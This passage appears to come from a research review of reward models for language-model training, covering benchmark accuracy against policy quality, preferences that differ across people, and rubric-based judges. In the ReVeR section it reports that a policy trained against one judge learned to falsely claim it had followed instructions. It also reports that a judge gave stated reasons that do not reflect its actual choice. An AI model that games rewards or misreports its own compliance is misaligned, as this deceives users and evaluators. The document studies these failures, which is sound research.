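The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Benchmark scores can rule out a very bad reward model, but in this experiment they didn't distinguish decent reward models from good ones.

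The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at best-of-n selection, but the policies trained with them barely improved. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't fix this. Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, so sharing a pre-trained base is not enough for a reward model to train a policy well. However, all three mismatched reward models have the same starting point, so they count as only one case. The cause is also unknown. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, which could contribute. They advise developers to apply the training method of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

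*R-Align* (2026) found an even sharper difference between two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which have similar accuracy on three preference benchmarks. Each judge supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, so this result may partly reflect the effect that Malik and colleagues found.

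*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a reason why accuracy predicts so little: it counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do more harm in training than others. The simplest kind of policy shows how this can happen. If the policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer, the gradient for answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$, and $\bar r$ is its average reward. Overrating an answer that the policy writes 20% of the time has 200 times the direct effect of overrating one that it writes 0.1% of the time by the same margin above average. An accuracy figure treats the two errors alike. The paper proposes measures that weight errors by their harm, and these usually predict the trained policy's quality better for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. The correlation can still be weak.

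Many of the experiments that favour reward models with written criteria don't test them on a changed policy. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), an 8B generative reward model, trained with supervision of its evaluation steps, labelled pairs of answers for DPO. The resulting policy had a higher average win rate than policies trained with scalar or rubric-based reward models. But the training was offline, with pairs collected in advance, so the reward model never scored what the policy wrote later. The main policy experiments for R3 and mR3 have the same limitation.

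In the mR3 experiment, benchmark accuracy again failed to predict the better policy. Nemotron-Multilingual, with 49 billion parameters, averaged 80.8 on the four preference benchmarks, compared with 85.0 for mR3. Each model labelled pairs for training a larger Qwen3 policy. The policy's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini on difficult requests in 23 languages rose from 39.1% to 47.0% with Nemotron's labels and to 45.2% with mR3's. But mR3's labels gave the better policy on knowledge and maths questions. The researchers did not try labels from Qwen3-14B without mR3's training, so the experiment can't show how much that training contributed.

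The evidence favours neither kind of reward model when the policy is changing. Scalar models with high accuracy failed in PPO, and a generative judge with good accuracy led to a collapse. The closest to a direct test is an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a panel rechecked each verifier's new credits as the policy changed. Only the weaker verifier got worse. A similar check on a scalar model and a rubric-agnostic model, built on the same base and scoring the same policy, would compare the two much better than their benchmark averages do.

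## Generalisation to people who disagree

Most preference benchmarks give each pair of answers one correct label, even when annotators disagreed. Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them misread an answer or lost concentration, and would choose differently on a second look. They can also disagree because one wants a short answer and another wants a long one, and a second look would not change that.

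Errors tend to cancel out as developers collect more labels, but differences in taste do not. Developers can't tell the two apart from a vote share. If 60% of annotators choose a terse answer, perhaps everyone slightly prefers it and many chose the other answer by mistake, or perhaps 40% want more detail. To find out, researchers need several choices from the same person. If someone's earlier choices predict their later ones better than the group's choices do, error can't explain all of the disagreement.

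### One score for two tastes

Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer terse answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. A Bradley–Terry model trained on their pooled choices learns a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ in favour of the terse answer. It would learn the same gap if every annotator preferred terse answers but 40% of the choices were mistakes. A policy that maximises only this score always answers tersely, so 40% of users never get the kind of answer they want.

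The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy softens this result, but the size of the effect doesn't depend on what users want. If the reference policy writes both kinds of answer equally often, the ideal trained policy favours terse answers by odds of $e^{0.41/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta=1$, 60% of its answers are terse, which happens to match the annotators' preferences. With $\beta=0.1$, about 98% are.

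Matching the annotators' split wouldn't satisfy more people. If 60% of users want terse answers and 40% want longer ones, a policy that answers tersely at random 60% of the time gives users the style they want in $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of cases, compared with 60% for a policy that is always terse. Unless some third kind of answer suits both groups, doing better than 60% requires knowing something about who is asking.

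### What a pooled score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that, in this setting, amounts to ranking each answer by its average share of the vote against the others:

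$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

where $A$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$.

With two answers, the majority's favourite wins. With three, it can lose. Suppose annotators also see a very detailed answer:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Terse | Detailed | Very detailed |
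| 40% | Detailed | Very detailed | Terse |

The terse answer gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, so it averages 60%. The detailed answer gets 40% against the terse one and 100% against the very detailed one, so it averages 70% and receives the highest score. Without the very detailed answer in the comparisons, the terse one scores highest, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

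Annotators can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer the very detailed answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would drop to 40% and the terse answer would win. Siththaranjan and Laidlaw warn that annotators may have an incentive to do this.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In the paper's invented example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they badly need. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also point out that giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group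 with extreme views dominate.

Their results are more favourable when the hidden context is only noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every answer and meets a mild technical condition, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their average utility. It can therefore handle many kinds of annotator error, but not always real differences between people.

### RMGAP and preferences stated in the prompt

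One way to deal with hidden context is to have users state their preferences in the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models take these preferences into account, using 1,097 test cases across chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

Each case began with a question from an existing benchmark, which language models answered in four different styles. The styles varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels for each, and any two styles had to differ by at least eight levels in total. A language model then compared the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that answer the only suitable one. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy answer with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community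 safety workshop.

Each prompt also has two paraphrases, for a total of 13,164 prompts. The preferences are constructed, since language models wrote both the tailored prompts and the answers. Other language models checked their quality, and the researchers inspected a random 20% by hand.

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of three kinds: scalar models, language models prompted as judges, and the implicit rewards of DPO policies. They measured how often each one chose the right answer from two and from four, and how often it ranked all four answers the same way for all three phrasings of a prompt:

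| Reward model | Right of two | Right of four | Same ranking for all phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranks all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, scores one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
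| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |
| *Random guessing* | *50%* | *25%* | *0.2%* |

The small scalar model was about as accurate as the best large judge and much more consistent. The judges that scored answers one at a time may have done badly partly because a tie counts as an error. The consistency measure is strict, since it counts even a swap between the two worst answers as an inconsistency, but that doesn't explain why the scalar model did so much better on it. The implicit rewards were less accurate. A DPO policy from the Tulu 3 family chose correctly between two answers 55.4% of the time, against 62.7% for the scalar model from the same family.

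Skywork-V2 scored about 73% on chat and safety, 68% on writing and 66% on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that maths and code answers are harder to tell apart because they have less room to differ in style.

RMGAP measures whether a reward model responds to a preference that the prompt makes clear. It doesn't test the 60/40 case, in which people with different tastes type the same prompt. Its 24 configurations also don't include a rubric-agnostic model such as R3.

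### Shared scores with personal weights

When the prompt doesn't reveal a user's taste, a reward model can learn it from a few of that person's choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train a model that gives each answer several scores instead of one. Everyone shares these scores, but each person $i$ has their own weights $w_i$:

$$r_i(x,y)=w_i^{\top}R(x,y)$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the list of shared scores, and the weights are never negative and add up to one. In the 60/40 example, one shared score might increase with brevity and another with detail. People who like terse answers would put most of their weight on the first.

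LoRe fits the shared scores and each annotator's weights together, using choices labelled with the annotator's identity. For a new person, it keeps the shared scores fixed and fits only that person's weights, so it needs little data.

Bose and colleagues tested this on two sets of real people. PRISM contains conversations between language models and participants from 75 countries. The other set has Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. In both, the researchers trained the shared scores on half of the people and tested on the other half:

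| | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New people | 643 | 20 |
| Choices available from each | About 4 | 50 |
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 61.0% | 60.0–64.3% |
| PAL, an earlier personalised model | 59.0% | 63.8–64.9% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 66.2–66.7% |

The Reddit ranges come from using 100 or 150 choices from each person in the training half.

If LoRe used the same weights for everyone, it would be the same kind of Bradley–Terry model as the one in the table, so the difference between the two is a reasonable measure of what the personal weights add. LoRe's accuracy also rose with more choices from each new person, so some of the disagreement in these datasets must come from stable differences in taste. On PRISM, PAL predicted the choices of people it had trained on almost as well as LoRe did (70.8%), but it failed on new people. A personalised model therefore needs testing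 on people who were not in its training data.

LoRe did even better on simulated people, with 93.3% accuracy for the most varied group, compared with 86.4% for one shared model. But the researchers created each simulated person's taste as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. Real people may have tastes that LoRe misses because no mixture of its shared scores can express them. The scores also have no names, so you can't tell from a person's weights what that person cares about.

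*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies the same idea to decisions that affect many people. A language model proposes several answers, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change over time, developers collect a few comparisons from new people, fit weights for each person, and add the resulting reward models to the jury. The shared scores stay the same, which avoids most of the work of retraining.

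Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person had weights on six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted personal models ordered 86–91% of answer pairs correctly. Freedman set the six dimensions by hand and used the same six to simulate the people, so these figures measure how well the method recovers weights when the shared scores are already right.

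The paper also bounds how out of date a jury can become. If its members come from the last $\omega$ rounds of recruitment and the population's values move by at most $\delta$ between rounds, the delay adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the distance between jury and population. A shorter window reduces this term but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well. The bound covers only values that the fixed scores can express. If people began to care about something that none of the scores captured, adding new jurors wouldn't help.

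### Ensembles that match the vote

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of annotators who preferred each answer. They train several reward models and give each a weight, so that the weighted vote of the models matches the vote of the people. The error they minimise is the average of

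$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)]-p(x,y_1,y_2)\Big)^2$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model $r_j$, the indicator is 1 if that model prefers $y_1$, and $p$ is the share of people who do. In the 60/40 example, a model that favours terse answers with weight 0.6 and one that favours detailed answers with weight 0.4 bring the error to zero. A single model that always votes for the terse answer has an error of $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$.

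Developers can then train a separate policy with each reward model. The system could show a user one answer from each policy, choose the policy that best fits the user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Random choice would preserve variety across many conversations, but in the 60/40 example it would give people the style they want only 52% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Finding a perfect ensemble can be computationally intractable, so they add one model at a time and train each new one on the remaining error. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that assigns all votes to one answer. This baseline is easy to beat, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with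 a score gap of 0.41 between two answers also predicts a 60/40 split. That split disappears only when a policy maximises the score. The stronger argument for the ensemble is that its separate policies can keep both kinds of answer.

Vote shares don't show which tastes go together. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer terse answers to detailed ones, and 60% prefer formal answers to casual ones. Anywhere from 20% to 60% of annotators could want both. An ensemble could match both votes and still contain a terse, formal policy that suits few real people. Halpern and colleagues accept this limitation and don't claim to reconstruct the actual groups.

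### Models that predict disagreement

A reward model can also estimate how much people disagree about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one that gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which criterion applied. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new model did so for 13.4% when answers were ranked by the low end of their range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

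Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a problem with models that predict a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The probability that people prefer $y_1$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60/40 split means that the fraction equals about 0.25. The gap could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 with a combined spread of 10, and comparisons alone can't show which.

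Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and half of the judgements put an answer above 1. If 84% put it above 0, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% do, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

In the experiments, these extra labels came from the Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek judge, so the scale of the predicted disagreement depends partly on another model's outputs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On PPE-P, another preference benchmark, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley–Terry. The Bradley–Terry model did not receive the extra labels, so some of the RewardBench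 gain may come from information in the judge's labels rather than from predicting disagreement.

Fang and colleagues also found that penalising uncertain answers improved best-of-n selection, according to a single larger reward model. A high standard deviation can warn developers that people disagree, but it doesn't show which answer a particular user would like. Only the methods that collect something from each person can do that:

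| Method | What a new person supplies | Test on people absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | A few choices | 71.0% on PRISM, 66–67% on Reddit |
| Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment | A small set of choices | Simulated people only |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Nothing | None, only new prompts |
| Variance model with extra labels | Nothing | None, only general benchmarks and policy training |
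| Personal rubric with a rubric-agnostic model | A rubric, or a history to derive one from | None found |

### A rubric for each person

A rubric-agnostic model could serve both groups in the 60/40 example with two rubrics, one for brevity and one for detail. It would need no labelled choices from users who write their own rubrics. For users who don't, *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that derives yes-or-no criteria from a person's history and scores an answer by the share of criteria it meets. Every criterion counts equally, so if brevity is one of a person's ten criteria, it makes up only a tenth of the score even if they care about it most.

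People can often recognise a better answer without being able to write down why. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators favoured the higher-quality of two outputs 66.9% of the time when they compared them directly. When annotators used a rubric, the higher-quality output scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Written criteria did better in *RubricBench* (2026), where two annotators who compared 100 pairs of answers chose correctly 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% with rubrics from a language model.

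The difference between 54.2% and 92.0% may come from the tasks or from the procedure, since the RubricBench annotators used the rubric to choose between two answers. In both studies the target was an answer's quality, so neither shows how well people can describe their own tastes. The low figure for machine-written rubrics suggests that systems that write a user's rubric automatically may work poorly. Pitis and colleagues similarly found earlier that GPT-4's guesses at the right criterion barely improved predictions of people's choices.

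People can interpret even a carefully written criterion differently. For example, "concise" might mean a sentence to one person and a page to another. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators applied the same rubric to 100 pairs of answers. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was weak on the more subjective criteria.

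*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) traces some disagreements to vague wording and others to the annotators' own interpretations. Making a rubric less vague may not bring a judge closer to what people meant. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made language-model judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

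Changing the reward model's rubric also isn't enough to personalise a policy. Suppose training uses the brevity rubric for 60% of users and the detail rubric for the rest, but nothing in the policy's prompt indicates which one applies. The user's taste is again hidden context, so the policy gets the most reward by answering everyone tersely. To personalise its answers, the policy needs the rubric, or other information about the user, as input both in training and in use.

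Personal rubrics also aren't enough when one answer has to serve everybody, as with a moderation rule for an online community, because someone must decide whose rubrics count and how to combine them. In Freedman's simulation, juries drawn equally from the three centuries voted on answers to a question about gender equality, and the most frequent winner depended on the voting rule. It was the answer favoured by 16th-century juries under plurality voting and instant-runoff voting, but the one favoured by 20th-century juries under Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins.

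Giving each demographic group its own rubric would raise the same problem within each group. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that leading reward models struggle with personalised assessment. R3, mR3 and RewardAnything have no known results on predicting real people's choices from those people's own rubrics, though some may exist. Such predictions would be the most important test of the claim that swapping rubrics solves the problem of disagreement.

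PRISM could provide such a test, because its participants stated their preferences and also gave feedback on answers. Researchers could turn each person's statements into a rubric and have R3 predict that person's choices. They could then repeat the test with no rubric and with another participant's rubric. If the other participant's rubric worked just as well, R3 would be relying on general quality instead of personal taste. The baseline would be LoRe's 71.0%, from about four choices per person.

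## What a written rubric lets people check

A personal rubric has one advantage over LoRe's unnamed weights even if both predict a person's choices equally well: the person can read it and object. But the text of a rubric only shows what the judge was asked to do. Someone who wants to check a score needs answers to four questions:

1. Can people read the criteria before training?
2. Can they see the verdict on each criterion?
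3. Does each verdict follow from its criterion? This is rubric fidelity.
4. Can they see how the verdicts make up the score?

With the ibuprofen rubric, a pharmacist could read the four criteria, see the verifier's four marks for answer B, and add up the weights to get 12/12. Checking rubric fidelity takes more work, because the pharmacist would have to read B and confirm that it names the interaction.

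| | Fixed rubric | Rubric-agnostic model | Rubric-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria readable before training | Yes, because developers finish the text first | Only if developers settle the rubric in advance, since the model accepts a new one at any time | No, because nobody wrote any |
| Verdict on each criterion | Only if the verifier marks criteria separately | Only if the model marks criteria separately or receives them one at a time | No, because the model returns one score |
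| Verdict follows from criterion | Needs a test, because the verifier may misapply the text | Needs a test, because a model can accept a rubric and ignore it | Does not apply |
| Calculation of the score | Visible with a weighted sum, hidden with one overall rating | The same | Hidden in the parameters |

The answers are similar for fixed-rubric and rubric-agnostic systems because most of these properties depend on how developers set up the judge. R3 normally gives one verdict for a whole rubric, but a developer could instead ask it for a true-or-false verdict on each criterion and add them up, so that people could see each verdict and the total. ArmoRM again doesn't fit neatly in either column, because people can see its 19 ratings and their weights but no text defines what the ratings measure.

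### Verdicts that anyone can repeat

Some criteria have answers that a computer can settle. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, use this in ReVeR, a reward model made of two language models with 4 billion parameters each. The first model reads only the user's instruction and writes about five criteria. Some are hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails. The others are principles, which get a mark from 0 to 100. The second model judges one answer at a time and can write and run short Python programs. The score is

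$$S=n+\frac{\bar p}{101}$$

where $n$ is the number of hard rules the answer meets and $\bar p$ is its average mark on the principles. The principles together add less than 1, so they matter only when two answers meet the same number of hard rules.

In one test case, a user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. Answer A has 16 and answer B has 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and scored A 3.10 and B 2.00. A's score reflects the three hard rules it met and the 10 out of 100 it got on the only principle. A reader who doubts the verdict can recount the letters.

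To train ReVeR, Liu and Wang had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write rubrics and verdicts without seeing which answer people preferred. They kept the 73% of examples in which the larger model's scores agreed with people's preference. This training raised average accuracy across eleven sets of benchmark pairs from 57.0% to 68.1%, compared with 66.3% for Rubric-ARM, which is larger than ReVeR. ReVeR's biggest lead was on precise instructions, but Rubric-ARM did better on the ordinary chat pairs of RewardBench, scoring 89.4% to ReVeR's 81.0%.

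### Higher accuracy from less useful rubrics

Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer further with reinforcement learning. A rubric earned a reward of 1 if the judge scored the preferred answer higher when using it, and 0 for a tie or a reversal. To measure the effect on the rubrics, they compared them with expert-written rubrics for 542 prompts in RubricBench, using F1, which combines the share of ReVeR's criteria that match an expert's with the share of the experts' criteria that ReVeR covers.

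| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference accuracy | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Match with expert rubrics (F1), chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert rubrics (F1), instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Share of hard rules, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of hard rules, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |

The paper calls the match with expert rubrics "rubric fidelity". This differs from the property defined above, because the comparison involved no judge, and a judge could apply a poor rubric faithfully. The result shows that training for accuracy can make the written rubric less like an expert's.

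The rubric writer's reward explains the change. The writer gets no reward when two answers tie, which often happens with hard rules because both answers meet them. Principles are marked out of 100, which nearly always separates the answers, so the writer learned to use more principles. On chat prompts, ties fell from 3.5% of pairs to 0.9%. Criteria such as a check that an answer was entirely in Spanish disappeared, and words such as "accurately" and "practical" became more common.

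But the judge applied principles badly. Before reinforcement learning, it chose the right answer on the instruction-following prompts in 75.8% of the pairs decided by hard rules but 43.4% of those decided by principles, which is worse than guessing.

Part of the drop in F1 may come from the language model that matched the criteria. For the prompt "how to drink water", it matched "organized, coherent" presentation to an expert's demand for clear steps, but did not count a later criterion about being clear and organised enough to follow as a match. The shift from hard rules to principles doesn't depend on that model. The accuracy gain is less certain, because it is only one point and comes from a single training run, and accuracy on the RubricBench prompts hardly changed. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change in the rubrics.

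Liu and Wang also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReVeR and two systems that compare answers in pairs, Rubric-ARM and the earlier Rubric-RM. The policy scores are averages over tests of instruction following and general requests:

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM, 8 billion | 63.9% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
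| Rubric-ARM, 8 billion | 66.3% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, before reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM, but training a policy against it with GRPO made the policy worse. On IFEval, the share of prompts on which the policy met every requirement fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. The policy had also learned to end answers by claiming to have followed the instructions, which it did in 56 of its 541 answers, compared with one for the starting policy.

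Liu and Wang point out that a claim of compliance can't change a word count that a program returns. But the lack of tools can't be the whole cause, because Rubric-RM has no tools either and its policy produced such a claim only once.

### The same rubric with different judges

Training results can vary with the judge even when the rubrics stay the same, which suggests that the criteria don't fully determine the verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. After training on science rubrics, scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

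The judges sometimes disagreed about criteria that left little room for interpretation. One rubric required an answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. Across four runs, these two judges disagreed by a large margin on about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Uniform leniency would do no harm in GRPO, but leniency towards only some violations would change which answers the policy learns from.

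To combine two judges, Liu, Harrington and colleagues read the probability $p(k)$ that each judge assigns to every rating $k$. They use the average rating $E$ and a measure of confidence:

$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p(k),\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k}(k-E)^2\,p(k)}$$

If a judge assigns equal probability to ratings of 2 and 4, its average rating is 3 and its confidence is 0.5. If the other judge assigns all its probability to 5, the confidence-weighted rating is 4.33, compared with an unweighted average of 4. When the judges differ by more than a set amount, the method discards the answer and doesn't train the policy on it.

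Confidence alone would not have helped with the bone-marrow answer. An average of 4.99 requires nearly all the probability to be on 5, so GPT-4o-mini's confidence was at least 0.96. Discarding the answer removes the false reward but also DeepSeek's correct objection.

With both confidence weighting and discarding, the HealthBench score rose to 0.364. The combined method also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used in training, graded the answers. Confidence weighting without discarding gave 0.330, below the best single judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, from 40.6% to 41.2%, was not statistically significant. The method is also sensitive to the discard threshold. On half of the HealthBench prompts, discarding answers when the ratings differed by more than 1.2 points gave 0.365, but a limit of 1.0 gave 0.235. This makes it hard to know how well the method would work elsewhere.

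These judges all read the full rubric and return one number, without giving reasons or scoring each criterion separately. Developers can use a disagreement to decide which answer to inspect, but they still have to find the disputed criterion themselves.

### Verdicts without words

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had small models judge one criterion at a time. They tried three ways of getting a verdict: having the model write "yes" or "no", comparing the probabilities it gave to the two words, and using a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the verdict from the model's internal activations, while the model stays unchanged.

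The table shows agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on answers to science questions. The measure, macro-F1, weights "met" and "not met" equally, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common verdict.

| Judge | Written verdict | Probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on GPT-4o's verdicts. When they trained the 1.7B model itself on such verdicts, its written verdicts scored 0.708, closing about two thirds of the gap to the probe. On a second dataset with more uniform rubrics, the trained model's written verdicts did better than the probe.

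GPT-4o is only a stand-in for human judges. On 600 verdicts from the second dataset, it agreed with a human annotator on 90.9%, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity, which are again the hardest criteria to define.

Using the 1.7B probe as the reward in GRPO raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. The 8B model's written verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The 8B probe raised it only to 0.506, although it agreed most closely with GPT-4o. Xie, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many extreme scores, so GRPO had little difference between answers to learn from. GPT-4o also scored the final policies, which favours judges trained to imitate it. However, human reviewers from the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the starting policy in 72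 of 100 blind comparisons.

A probe gives people a score for each criterion and a total they can recompute, but no reasons for the scores. It also learns what counts as "met" from GPT-4o's labels, so part of the standard is in its parameters.

### Learned weights on readable criteria

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can learn its standard from preferences, as a scalar model does, and still show it as text. GPT-OSS-120B looked at pairs of answers and wrote criteria that distinguished the preferred one. The system keeps a bank of about a thousand criteria and picks six for each prompt before the judge sees any answers. Auto-Rubric also learns criteria from preferences, but uses the same set for every prompt.

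The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the cases closest to it. After each round of training, the researchers looked for pairs of answers that the system ranked wrongly or by a narrow margin. They had a language model write more answers that were plausible but worse than the preferred one, and derived new criteria from these difficult cases.

To compare answers $a$ and $b$, the system computes

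$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(a,b)$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is how relevant criterion $i$ is to the prompt, $w_i$ is its general importance and $z_i$ is the judge's verdict. If only $a$ passes, $z_i$ gains 1, and if only $b$ passes, it loses 1. The judge's preference between the two on that criterion adds or subtracts another 0.25.

Suppose three criteria have combined weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only answer $a$ passes the first criterion, and it is also better on it, which adds 0.625. Both answers pass the second, but $b$ is better, which subtracts 0.075. Both fail the third, but $a$ is slightly better, which adds 0.05. The total is 0.60 in favour of $a$, and a reader can see that nearly all of it comes from the first criterion.

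On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly 59.0% of the time with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with Support Vector Rubrics and 83.1% with human rubrics. The Support Vector Rubrics bank also worked with four other judges, which chose correctly between 77.4% and 82.4% of the time. The advantage did not carry over to three general benchmarks, where GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2% with Support Vector Rubrics and 87.0% without a rubric, while Skywork averaged 90.3%.

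Support Vector Rubrics matched human rubrics in accuracy, but the two disagreed on 26.8% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one case, a user wanted help polishing a personal statement, and Support Vector Rubrics chose a list of suggestions over the finished text because its criteria rewarded bullet points and coherence. Sun and colleagues could trace the mistake to a missing criterion about doing the requested task, which would have been much harder with a scalar score.

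The weights are harder to understand than the criteria. When the researchers weighted the six chosen criteria equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so someone who read only the text of the criteria would miss much of the standard. Readers can also see the weights, but not the reasons for them. A small neural network chooses the criteria from the words in the prompt, and a user who adds a criterion must set its weight by hand or retrain that network. The system therefore adapts more easily to new prompts than to a new user's wishes. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy with the system, so nobody yet knows whether a policy would learn to exploit the criteria.

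### Whether an explanation gives the cause

Many judges also write a reason for their verdict, but that reason may not describe how they reached it. On the request for 15 p's, Rubric-ARM's judge preferred B, the answer with 13, in both orders and in all three repeats. In one order it wrote that "only Response B satisfies" the requirement. With the answers swapped, it wrote that both failed but B came closer. The stated reason changed while the choice stayed the same, so neither reason can fully explain the choice. This single example doesn't show how often explanations fail in this way.

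R3's accuracy barely changed when Anugraha and colleagues removed its short explanations, so its verdicts don't depend on them. Another reason for caution is that in 33.0% of cases in the probe experiment, the probe on the 1.7B model agreed with GPT-4o but the model's written verdict did not. The model contained information that could have supported a better verdict but did not reach the text. This doesn't prove that the model used the information for anything, or that a longer explanation would have been false.

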